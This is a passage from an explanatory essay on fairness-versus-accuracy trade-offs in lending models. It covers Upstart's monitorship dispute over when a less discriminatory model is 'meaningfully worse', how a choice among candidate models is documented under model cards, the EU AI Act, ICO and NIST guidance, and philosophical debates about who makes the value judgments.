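The remaining condition was that the alternative must not perform "meaningfully worse" than the current model. The law gave little guidance on what that meant. Under the official commentary on one federal lending regulation, the test was whether the lender could reasonably achieve the business need "as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while others have asked only whether it is "viable". One court said that "equally effective"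 means comparable rather than identical. The monitor knew of no case that applied any of these phrases to a comparison like Upstart's.

The parties argued over this test between 2020 and 2024, before federal and state policy changed in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop states from enforcing their own laws, but this one made federal action against a lender in Upstart's position less likely.

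### Two alternative models

The monitor focused on two of the models it had found. Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor assumed the current model's predictions were exactly right to estimate the effects on business.

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error (points) | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in accepted loans (%) | +3.7 | +10.5 |
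| Change in expected profit for banks and investors (%) | −3.6 | −12.2 |
| Change in their annual rate of return (percentage points) | −0.45 | −1.27 |

Both models had higher approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 raised them more and brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would directly increase its income. The banks and investors would bear the loss, although Upstart could suffer later if they took their money elsewhere.

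The profit figures should be treated with some caution because they assume that the current model is right about everybody. Under that assumption, a model that offers somebody a cheaper loan will tend to look wrong, even if the applicant is a safer borrower than the current model predicts. Relman Colfax acknowledges that the assumption is false. On one set of past loans, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 overestimated them least. The records also contain no repayment data for people whom Upstart refused, so the calculation could miss profitable customers.

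The monitor also checked whether the alternatives would harm borrowers by giving them loans they could not repay. Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying people who would default, which suggests that most of its extra error came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 missed more people who would default but wrongly flagged fewer who would repay, so applicants would have more access to credit and more loans would end in default.

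### How much worse is too much?

The monitor would have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. It reached this conclusion as follows:

1. Divide the data on past borrowers into five parts, or "folds". Train the current model on four of them and measure its error on the fifth, then repeat until every fold has been used for testing.
2. Average the five errors, and use the differences between them to calculate the standard error of the average. For Upstart's model, this was 10 points.
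3. Accept an alternative if its average error is within one standard error of the current model's.

The monitor used a range of one standard error on either side of the average, which it called the "Uncertainty Interval". This range should contain about 68 per cent of results on similar data. Model 2 passed because its error was only 4.8 points higher than the current model's, but Model 4 failed. Both would have passed with a range of two standard errors. The monitor preferred the narrower range because an alternative model's own performance is also uncertain.

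The reasoning behind the test was that Upstart already accepts this uncertainty when it deploys a model. If Upstart is willing to use a model whose error might be 10 points higher than expected, it would struggle to argue that an alternative with an error 5 points higher cannot serve the same purpose.

Upstart objected that the monitor made the wrong comparison. Upstart's method tests both models on the same folds and measures the difference between them directly. The two methods can disagree.

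| Fold | Error of current model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 3 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 4 | 490 | 493 | 3 |
| 5 | 520 | 527 | 7 |
| **Average** | **500** | **505** | **5** |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is worse on every fold, and the average difference of 5 points has a standard error of only 0.7. Some borrowers are hard for any model to predict, and a fold that contains many of them raises both models' errors. Subtracting one error from the other removes most of this shared variation.

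Upstart is right that comparing two models directly is the better way to find out whether one is less accurate. The monitor replied, fairly, that a real difference can still be too small to matter to the business. But the width of the Uncertainty Interval depends on how much data the lender has, so it does not measure what matters to the business either.

Suppose our bank uses A, which classified about 86 per cent of 1,000 test applicants correctly. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so B, with an accuracy of 85 per cent, is within one standard error of A and passes. If the bank had tested A on 10,000 applicants, the standard error would be about 0.35 points and B would fail, even though the bank's need for accuracy would be the same. Upstart's method has the opposite weakness, since with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

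Upstart normally used at least 15 folds instead of five. That would have narrowed the interval to about 5 points, and Model 2 would have passed by only 0.2 points. Relman Colfax thought 5 points was probably too narrow because the results from the extra folds were not independent of one another.

The monitor compared its approach to "banding", a hiring practice in which employers treat applicants with similar test scores as equal because small differences could be due to chance. Courts have accepted this practice. The comparison supports the monitor's approach only partly, because chance usually affects each applicant's score separately, while two models tested on the same borrowers share much of their chance error.

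The monitor got better evidence from a separate experiment, which trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. If this is typical, much of the accuracy a lender keeps by rejecting an alternative may disappear when it applies its model to new borrowers.

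However, the experiment may have favored the alternative, because the monitor chose which inputs to remove using data up to early 2021, which included information from the test period. The monitor did not know how much this affected the result. This was also only one experiment on a simplified model, so 0.4 points is not a reliable estimate of Model 2's real disadvantage.

Relman Colfax reports that some lenders decide in advance what counts as a meaningful loss, such as a 5 per cent fall in a standard measure of performance. They may use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. A lender that tolerates a 5 per cent fall in its current model would have little reason to reject a fairer model for the same loss. This limit seems a better basis than the Uncertainty Interval, because it comes from what the lender does when fairness is not at issue.

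It would not necessarily have helped Model 2. Upstart typically replaced its model only if the new one reduced the error by at least 1 point, because updates are costly. That suggests Upstart might ignore differences smaller than 1 point, but the difference for Model 2 was nearly five times as large. Upstart also argued that it could not accept as wide a tolerance as an ordinary bank, because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible.

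### The impasse

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished the analysis, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. The monitor therefore recommended using its method for future updates rather than adopting a particular model.

Upstart accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to improve its testing before every update, to use the 0.90 threshold and to search for alternatives whenever it found a large disparity. But it refused to accept alternatives on the basis of the Uncertainty Interval. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the parties could not agree on another standard.

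The report warns that if a lender requires an alternative to perform exactly as well as its current model, it will "rarely if ever" adopt one. Developers train the current model to do as well as possible on a chosen measure, so a model that also has to reduce disparities will often score slightly worse on that measure. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Under the same requirement, a bank that used A would have to keep it, as the previous section showed.

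The warning is most convincing when the lender's current model is already on the frontier. Otherwise, a better search may find a fairer model that is just as accurate, as Auerbach and colleagues found for the hospital's intensive care programme. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

Upstart also developed a new search method, in which a second model examines the first model's disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Because of the cost of running it, Upstart planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, and would generally use a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. A model with a ratio of 0.83, like B in the earlier example, would therefore not get the search that Upstart considered more effective. The monitor recommended using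 any effective method whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

Relman Colfax did not claim that the law was certain to support its standard. A court might agree with Upstart and require equal accuracy, or it might require a lender to accept an even larger loss of accuracy than Relman Colfax had proposed. Some lenders already accepted larger losses under their internal rules.

To get around the disagreement, Upstart proposed offering lower interest rates to some disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Each partner bank would decide whether to take part. US lending law explicitly allowed such "special purpose credit programs", and the proposal would have helped some borrowers without requiring the parties to agree on a less accurate model. The monitor and the two advocacy organisations discussed it but decided they were not in a position to collaborate on it or endorse it, and they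 expressed no view on its merits.

The parties agreed that regulators should tell lenders how to find less discriminatory models and when to adopt them. Without such guidance, Upstart could keep its own standard and the monitor could only publish its objections.

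## How is the choice documented?

Outsiders know how Upstart and its monitor disagreed because the monitor published its reports. Most lenders have no monitor, so anyone who wants to question a lender's choice of model depends on what the lender records. Suppose the bank's directors delegate the decision to a credit committee, which chooses model C. If the committee records only that C is 83 per cent accurate and has an approval gap of 5 points, a rejected applicant cannot tell which other models it could have chosen.

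### A specimen record

This invented record contains what a reader would need to reconstruct the choice and argue against it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Accuracy against recorded repayment; gap in approval rates between men and women |
| Data | 10,000 past borrowers, half of them women, whose records played no part in training or selecting the models. The bank does not know whether people it refused would have repaid, so the test leaves them out. |
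| Models found (accuracy, gap) | A (86, 18), B (85, 10), C (83, 5), D (80, 2), E (84, 12), F (82, 6), G (81, 4) |
| Rejected as dominated | E (by B) and F (by C) |
| Rejected after discussion | A, B, D and G; B was the closest rival |
| Chosen | C |
| Trade-off accepted | Compared with B, C gives up 2 points of accuracy for 5 points of disparity, which implies a weight of at least 0.4. |
| Who chose | The credit committee, by four votes to two (names in the minutes). The developers advised but did not vote. |
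| Reasons | Per 10,000 applicants, C makes about 200 more mistakes than B, but narrows the gap by as much as approving 250 more women would. The majority thought this worthwhile because women whom the bank refuses have few other lenders. The minority expected more bad loans and higher interest rates. |
| Review | In 12 months, or sooner if the gap exceeds 7 points |

The list of rejected models lets a reader check the weight. With a constant weight, C is best only between 0.4 and 1, so choosing C commits the committee to that range. If the record had listed only A as an alternative, the reader could have inferred only that the weight was at least 0.23, because C is 3 points less accurate than A and narrows the gap by 13 points. Leaving out B would make the choice look much easier than it was.

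A recorded weight also helps people hold the committee accountable for later decisions. Suppose that at the next review the developers offer a model with 82 per cent accuracy and a gap of 2 points. Switching from C to this model would lose one point of accuracy but reduce disparity by three points, which is worthwhile at any weight above 0.33. If the committee refused, an applicant could ask why it now placed less value on reducing disparity.

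The rate of exchange of 0.4 between B and C is an estimate. If the two models disagree on 10 per cent of the borrowers in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.6 points for the difference in accuracy and 1.2 points for the difference in the gap. The rate could then be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.6, so a fuller record would include these margins.

The committee may have capped the gap at 5 points instead of using a weight. That rule also picks C, and the record should then state the cap and the reason for it. The weight of 0.4 relates one accuracy score to one approval gap, not accuracy to fairness in general. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) challenges the common view that a formal trade-off between two measures corresponds directly to a conflict between the values behind them. Somebody who thinks the approval gap is a poor measure of fairness can reject the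 weight without caring any less about fairness.

### What existing instruments require

A bank could consider at least four official or widely known templates, but none would clearly require it to list B and its scores.

| Instrument | Rejected models | Identity of the chooser | Who may read the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards (voluntary) | Not requested | Only the developer's name | Anyone who receives the card, including the public if the developer publishes it |
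| EU AI Act, technical documentation (law, but postponed) | Not requested | Only the people who sign the test reports | National authorities |
| UK data protection guidance | Reasons for rejecting technical approaches, "if relevant" | Clear lines of accountability and independent approval | Auditors and the regulator; individuals get an explanation "where appropriate" |
| NIST risk framework (voluntary, US) | Not requested | Part of its idea of transparency, but with no set form of record | Depends on the reader's role |

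### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer releases with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections, including the intended use, the evaluation data, results broken down by group, and ethical considerations. Under this proposal, developers would explain why they chose their performance measures and decision thresholds, list every type of error, and explain which ones they prioritized and why. In surveillance, for example, the people watching may want few missed detections, while the people being watched want few false alarms.

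These prompts cover part of the bank's record. The committee would have to explain why it measured the approval gap, but not why it turned down model B. Although Mitchell and colleagues hope that people will use the cards to compare candidate models, each card describes an already released model. They want the card to name the developer so that readers can look for conflicts of interest, but the name doesn't tell readers who made the final choice.

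Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Among older men, an unusually large share of the faces it labels as smiling are not smiling. The card gives the decision threshold, 0.5, and mentions that all four error rates lie between 4 and 14 per cent at that threshold. A reader can see the disparity but not whether another threshold or another model would have reduced it. For digital cards, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a slider that shows how performance changes with the threshold. This would let readers see some of the alternatives, but only versions of the same model.

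The second example card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting", for a model that detects toxic comments, compares the model's first and fifth versions. The first performed badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed more evenly across terms. This comparison is closer to a list of rejected models, although a superseded version is usually easier to beat than a serious alternative.

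Mitchell and colleagues intend model cards partly for people affected by a model, and hope these people can use the cards to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that the cards depend on the integrity of whoever writes them, so they recommend outside audits as well.

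How often published model cards state a fairness trade-off is unknown. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This is evidence about whether documentation attracts users, but not about whether it explains a choice of model. Counting completed sections would not be enough either, because a developer can fill in "ethical considerations" at length without naming an alternative. It would be more useful to count the cards that name a rejected model and give its scores and the reason for rejecting it.

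### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A bank that developed such a system for use in the EU would have to prepare technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this must include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

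This wording is narrower than it first appears. A bank that preferred C to B to reduce discrimination would probably have to describe the decision, since the same annex also covers accuracy for specific groups and "potentially discriminatory impacts". A bank that chose B because it was more profitable could argue that the decision was unrelated to complying with the Act. It would still have to give the rationale for its key design choices and state what the system is designed to optimise, but it could write that it optimised accuracy because bad loans are expensive, without mentioning C.

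The annex also requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. A signature shows who vouches for the measurements. If a data scientist signs the report and a committee then picks C, the committee members' names don't have to appear on the report.

Officials are the main readers of this documentation. Providers must keep it available to national authorities for ten years, according to Maker Label Studio, a supplier of document templates that is not a legal authority. The annex does not give rejected applicants access to it. The Commission could require more without new legislation, because *Article 11* of the Act allows it to amend the annex in light of technical progress. Any amendment must be meant to help assess compliance, so anyone proposing to add rejected models would have to argue that authorities need them to assess compliance.

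These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### The UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, comes closest to asking for the specimen record. Its guidance *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* tells organisations to document trade-offs "to an auditable standard". They should record how they identified and assessed the trade-offs, what they prioritised and why, and why they adopted or rejected particular technical approaches. They should also review the decision regularly, taking into account the views of people whose data the system uses.

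However, a "technical approach" need not be a model. The bank could explain that it had considered separate thresholds for men and women and rejected them on legal advice, which would satisfy the wording without revealing B's scores. The guidance on data protection impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before high-risk uses of personal data, goes a little further. An assessment should show that the organisation considered less risky ways to achieve the same purpose and explain why it did not choose them. If the risk is discrimination, D and G are arguably less risky alternatives to C, so the committee would have to discuss them, but not B, which has a larger gap than C.

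The ICO is more demanding about who decides. Senior managers cannot delegate these issues to data scientists, and the final decision should have clear lines of accountability and independent approval. An organisation that buys a model must evaluate the trade-offs itself instead of relying on the seller. The ICO also suggests that deciding on a model's key measures, such as the balance between false positives and false negatives, may help make an organisation a "controller", the party with the main legal responsibility for the data. A software company that chose C before selling it to the bank might therefore share that responsibility.

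Applicants have weaker guarantees. The bank should explain trade-offs to them "where appropriate" and normally consult them or their representatives during the impact assessment, but it can decline to consult if that would compromise commercial confidentiality. The ICO suggests, as optional good practice, preparing a second, less technical version of the assessment. The bank's version could keep the table of models and the reasons for the choice, and omit the details of how the models work.

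### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), states that fairness, accuracy, privacy and other goals can conflict. Analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. The chapter says organisations should resolve trade-offs in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable", but it gives no method for doing so.

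The framework's definition of transparency includes when and how people made decisions about deployment, "and by whom". This explicitly covers whoever chose the model, but it does not require a written record of who that was. Under the framework, readers should receive information suited to their role, and organisations may take account of the cost and the need to protect proprietary information, so a bank could follow it and show an applicant very little.

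NIST's *Manage*, part of a set of suggestions that accompanies its framework, also covers whether an organisation should deploy the system at all. A line on this would be useful in the specimen record, since the committee never compared its seven models with the loan officers they might replace. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the suggestions afterwards.

### When a considered choice is "fair enough"

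Good records would matter even more if regulators judged choices by how carefully they were made. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) propose something close to this in *Fair-Enough AI*. They begin with a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overestimates risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more errors overall. The third is as accurate as the first and has equal error rates like the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

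Bambauer and Zarsky complain that lawmakers promise accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, then criticise developers for whichever one they give up. They cite a medical review that faulted one set of heart-risk scores for steering Black patients towards lower-risk treatment, and in the next paragraph faulted another for steering them towards higher-risk treatment. Both criticisms may be right, because some patients benefit from seeming healthier and others from seeming sicker. But together the criticisms give a developer little guidance on which trade-off to choose.

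Under their proposal, a regulator should accept an algorithm as fair enough if it meets these conditions:

1. No statute, regulation or court decision clearly settles which form of fairness comes first.
2. The developer has already made every improvement that would not make the algorithm worse in some other respect.
3. The developer has made the remaining trade-offs consciously and with care.

They also advise developers to document and justify their choices. For the bank, the conditions rule out only E and F, so any of the other five models, including A with its 18-point gap, could be fair enough.

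The main argument for the proposal is that developers need to know the rules in advance. If a regulator can fault B for its gap and D for its accuracy, no choice is safe, and the bank has little reason to write down what it gave up. Bambauer and Zarsky compare the situation to a lawsuit over a car's design, where a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the plaintiff's preferred design would be safer in some accidents but more dangerous in more common ones. Bambauer and Zarsky also expect published reasons to help developers, regulators and the public learn from one another, and suggest shielding companies from some legal risks in exchange for "radical transparency".

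One objection to the proposal is that it rewards procedure regardless of the result. Suppose one bank holds three meetings, writes ten pages of reasons and deploys A, while another deploys C after a short conversation. Under the proposal, the first bank has a better claim to be fair enough, although its approval gap is more than three times as large. The women it refuses benefit from the ten pages only if they can use them to change the decision.

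Bambauer and Zarsky can answer that they set a substantive test, because needless flaws remain open to criticism. But the test excludes fewer models as more goals count. They discuss five kinds of unfairness: inaccuracy, bias, large differences in treatment between similar people, vulnerability to manipulation, and opacity. If 100 models were scored at random on five unrelated criteria, about 44 would be non-dominated, as calculated earlier. A developer could therefore defend many mediocre models by pointing to something each does well.

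They also suggest a stricter test, under which a company should make any improvement that does only "minimal" harm to other forms of fairness. That might rule out A, since B narrows the gap by eight points while losing one point of accuracy. But someone would have to decide whether one point is minimal, which is much the same question that Upstart and its monitor could not settle.

Other critics want firmer rules. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which argued that process-based rules allow superficial compliance and recommended clear prohibitions instead. *Against AI Half Measures*, by a group that includes law professors at Boston University and Washington University, calls AI ethics "a poor substitute for laws" and urges lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. Bambauer and Zarsky share the doubts about purely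 procedural safeguards, but they argue that a prohibition also requires ranking values, and that banning an algorithm may preserve less accurate and more biased human decisions.

That reply is a good reason to compare a system with what it would replace, but it does not make A fair. The proposal is more convincing as a limit on punishment, because a regulator that has never said how large a gap is acceptable should hesitate to fine a bank for guessing wrong. The regulator could still require the bank to switch to C, and a record that listed C would make that much easier.

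## Does handing over a set of models expose the value judgment or hide it?

The credit committee could explain why it preferred C to B only because the developers had shown it both models. If the developers had delivered C alone as the best model, they would have settled the trade-off themselves, and the committee might never have known it existed. This is the basic argument for handing over a set. Critics reply that developers make many value judgments before anybody sees the set, and that a neat table of seven models can make those judgments harder to notice.

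### Where science stops

The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth hold that researchers can compute the trade-off between error and unfairness, but society has to choose a point on the curve. In a talk about their book, *The Ethical Algorithm*, Kearns (2019) described plots of this trade-off for three datasets, including one on reoffending and one on school performance. A user can choose the lowest error with the most unfairness, no unfairness with the highest error, or something in between. "This is where science has to stop and policy has to start," he said. The right point for criminal risk assessment may be wrong for online advertising.

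Kearns treats privacy the same way. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to statistics. More noise protects each person better but makes the statistics less accurate. The definition leaves the amount of noise open, and Kearns thinks it should, because a medical record needs more protection than a list of the apps on a phone. When the US Census Bureau decided to use the method for its 2020 statistics, it still had to choose how much noise to add.

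*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) compares algorithms with human decision makers. If an admissions officer rejects an applicant, nobody can rerun the decision with one fact changed, and the officer may not know the real reason for it. Investigators can rerun an algorithm with one fact changed. The paper separates the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the screener. Somebody has to choose the trainer's objective, inputs and sample of past cases. An investigator can then ask whether a disparity comes from one of these three choices, from the screener, or from real differences between the groups.

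They expect this to force institutions to make these decisions openly. For example, an elite college might find that admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades, because some of those students had attended schools with fewer resources. The algorithm would quantify the trade-off, and the college would have to say whether it was acceptable.

But Kleinberg and colleagues expect these benefits only if regulation makes organisations store the data and every component of the algorithm, and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The requirement also matters for frontiers, because if the bank keeps its data and trainer, an outside expert can search again with a different objective and may find models the developers never listed. An expert who has only model C can test it but cannot find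 out what else was available.

The committee's choice is also a human decision, so the doubts about the admissions officer apply to it too. Its members may have chosen C for one reason and recorded another. Outsiders can use the list of models to test the recorded reasons, though not to learn the members' motives. If the committee had picked A "to avoid bad loans" when B led to fewer of them, outsiders could see that the stated reason didn't support choosing A over B.

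Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, similarly argue that having to state objectives explicitly may expose trade-offs that public policy had obscured. They add that better technical explanations will not solve some of the hardest problems, which concern the accountability of the organisations that use machine learning.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science argued about the same division of labour in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has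 no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists have to make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same vaccine might be given to children or to animals, so no single standard of evidence would suit every use.

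Suppose a loan applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying. A developer who reports only "will repay" has already decided how to weigh a bad loan against a mistaken refusal, whereas reporting 70 per cent leaves that decision to the lender. If both mistakes cost the same, the lender should approve anyone above 50 per cent, including this applicant. If a bad loan costs six times as much as a mistaken refusal, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent, and the lender should refuse. Handing over a frontier extends Jeffrey's idea from single predictions to whole models.

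Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 70 per cent is the right figure. A supporter of Jeffrey can answer that being 70 per cent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

Rudner's argument applies most strongly to frontiers when developers delete a model. In a test on 1,000 applicants, B's leads over E in accuracy and in the approval gap would each be about one standard error. If the developers had no earlier reason to favour either model, and the errors in the two measurements were unrelated, the probability that B really dominates E would be about 70 per cent. Deleting E means accepting that it is dominated. Jeffrey's approach would be to keep E on the list and report the 70 per cent probability beside it, which would make the list longer.

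This works only for doubts that developers can express as probabilities. Whether the bank ought to predict repayment or profit is not a hypothesis, so a probability can't replace that decision.

### Mapping the options

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke contrasts advisers who argue for one policy with "honest brokers", who set out a range of policies and leave the choice to decision makers. He also warns against advisers who promote a policy while appearing only to report the science. By this standard, developers who deliver C as "the best model" are promoting C, whether or not they mean to.

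In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), Martin Kowarsch and Ottmar Edenhofer, who had co-chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's working group on reducing emissions, compare advisers to mapmakers. In their model, advisers explore several routes to a policy goal, along with the side effects and value assumptions of each. People may revise the goal once they see what reaching it would involve.

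Unlike Kearns, who has researchers finish their part before policymakers start, Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect the two groups to go back and forth. They also don't assume that advisers can keep facts and values apart. A bank that followed their approach would let the committee ask the developers for more work. After seeing the table, a member might ask how many of C's extra mistakes are bad loans. If the developers then redrew the frontier using costs instead of accuracy, E could return to it, as an earlier section showed.

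### Judgments made before the list

An example from Kearns's own talk suggests that people make policy choices well before they draw the curve. A college predicts which applicants will succeed from their school grades and scores on the SAT, an admissions test. Applicants from a small minority group are slightly more likely to succeed than others, but they have lower test scores because they cannot afford coaching and repeated attempts. The most accurate single rule for everybody rejects every qualified applicant from the minority. Separate rules for the two groups would be fairer and more accurate for both.

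Many laws forbid the college to use race in this way, so the trade-off on its plot exists partly because lawmakers had already banned separate rules by race. They may have had good reasons, but an official who sees only the frontier for single rules could easily mistake the trade-off for a fact about the applicants.

Disclosure can reveal some judgments of this kind better than others. *Limits of value transparency in machine learning* discusses three ways in which values enter a system:

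- Problem formulation, such as deciding what the system should predict.
- Inductive risk, which is Rudner's problem of how to weigh possible mistakes.
- Specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way that nobody intended.

The article argues that disclosing value judgments after the fact is well suited only to problem formulation, and that specification gaming causes serious difficulties even for disclosure planned in advance. For example, a lending model could narrow the approval gap by approving women who are unlikely to repay and refusing women who would. Its accuracy could still be 83 per cent and its gap 5 points, and the developers could not disclose this value judgment because they had never noticed it.

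The way developers present the list may also influence the choice. Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who concluded from decades of research that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so two logically equivalent questions can get different answers. A committee might pick C from a table, which implies a weight of at least 0.4, but answer 0.2 when asked directly how much accuracy it would give up to reduce disparity by one point. It would then be unclear which answer, if either, was the committee's real view.

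Developers who deliver a single model make all these judgments and also choose the model, which is a good argument against going back to one model. But delivering a set can still give a committee false confidence. After comparing seven models, the committee may believe it made all the choices itself, whereas it would know that somebody else had made them if it had received one finished model. The developers can reduce this risk by stating their assumptions and showing how the list of models changes under other assumptions.

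### Who gets to choose?

Kearns leaves the choice to "somebody or society", and in practice that may be the company that built the model. He and Roth like technical remedies partly because firms such as Google and Facebook could apply them at once, while new laws take years. *The algorithmic trade-off between accuracy and ethics*, a review of their book in strategy+business, points out that this assumes companies are skilled enough to adjust their algorithms and have leaders willing to do so even when it reduces profits.

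Passing the choice to customers causes different problems. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs, and reported that it wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

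A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so customers who could adjust it could, in effect, choose any point on a curve. Amazon said in its defence that the ACLU had picked the wrong point. But if a police force had picked the same point, the people it searched for would have had no say. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides were appealing to different standards, one based on agreements with customers and the other on assurances to the public, and that nobody had settled which should take priority.

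Frontiers arguably didn't create this problem, since applicants have no say over a single model either. A list at least gives outsiders a specific alternative to demand, as Upstart's monitor could do by pointing to Model 2. Disclosure gave Upstart's critics a better argument, but Upstart still made the decision.

### Justice on two axes

Even when a bank gives a named committee full authority and an accurate table, the committee can still be answering too narrow a question. Ben Green and Lily Hu (2018) argue in *The Myth in the Methodology* that research on fair machine learning tends to turn a moral and political debate into a technical one about metrics. For example, someone might ask whether a court should jail people based on predictions at all, and be told whether the predictions are equally well calibrated for each group.

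Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton make a related criticism in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-Ideal Perspective* (2020). They compare fairness metrics to a style of political philosophy that describes an ideally just world and measures how far the real one falls short. The size of the shortfall does not show how the injustice arose or who should correct it. For example, B's approval gap might result from lower pay for women, or from the bank's own past refusals, which left women with little credit history. B would be at the same point on the plot in both cases, but the bank would bear more responsibility for the gap in the second, and a different remedy might be appropriate.

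In his later paper on trade-offs, Fazelpour criticises the "convenient division of labor" in which technical researchers find the trade-off and philosophers and policymakers then decide which value matters more. This division assumes that a less accurate model leads to less accurate decisions. Whether it does depends on what the measures capture, how the model interacts with the rest of the decision process, and what happens over time.

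The rest of the process can matter. In this invented example, a loan officer checks every approval and stops half of the bad loans without stopping any good ones. The mistakes below are per 100 applicants.

| Model | Bad loans before the check | Mistaken refusals | Accuracy of the model (%) | Accuracy of the final decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 9 | 85 | 88 |
| C | 11 | 6 | 83 | 88.5 |

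Although C is the less accurate model, it leads to more accurate decisions because the officer can correct bad loans but not refusals. If the final approval gap is also smaller with C, then C dominates B in the decisions applicants receive, and the committee would have been debating a trade-off that it did not face.

Fazelpour would keep formal trade-offs. He accepts that they can bring rigour to a discussion, and that looking at the wider process often uncovers new conflicts between values. The bank could answer his objection by measuring final decisions and redrawing the frontier. Green and Hu's objection is harder to meet this way, because no point on the plot represents the option of not using prediction to make the decision. The committee would have to discuss that option separately, before looking at the seven models.

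### When nobody chooses

A frontier can include five models without ranking them, but the bank can use only one model to process applications. If the committee cannot agree, the current model stays in use. If the bank bought software with an adjustable trade-off, it may keep the seller's default setting.

Delay can have large effects. Suppose the bank uses A for another year while the committee argues, and receives 10,000 applications, half of them from women. A's approval gap is 13 points larger than C's, which is equivalent to refusing 650 more women. Upstart had not yet decided about Model 2 when an update to its lending model made the decision irrelevant.

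Goodman uses Ruth Chang's term "drifting" for this kind of outcome, in which people end up with an option without committing to it. He suspects that research on algorithmic fairness has had little impact because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition of fairness unless legislation makes them. He cites no survey, but the impasse at Upstart fits his explanation.

Delivering one model avoids the delay, but only because the developers have already chosen. The bank can also avoid it by setting a deadline. Before the committee meets, the bank can record which model will stay in use during the discussion and what will happen if members still disagree on a given date. This default is also a choice, but people can object to it if the bank has announced and justified it.

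### Compromises that depend on vagueness

A frontier could also reveal too much, though the critics so far have mostly complained that it reveals too little. Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors on *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argued in 1995 for the value of "incompletely theorized agreements". People who disagree about basic principles can often agree on a particular result, and they can live together more easily if nobody makes them settle the principles first.

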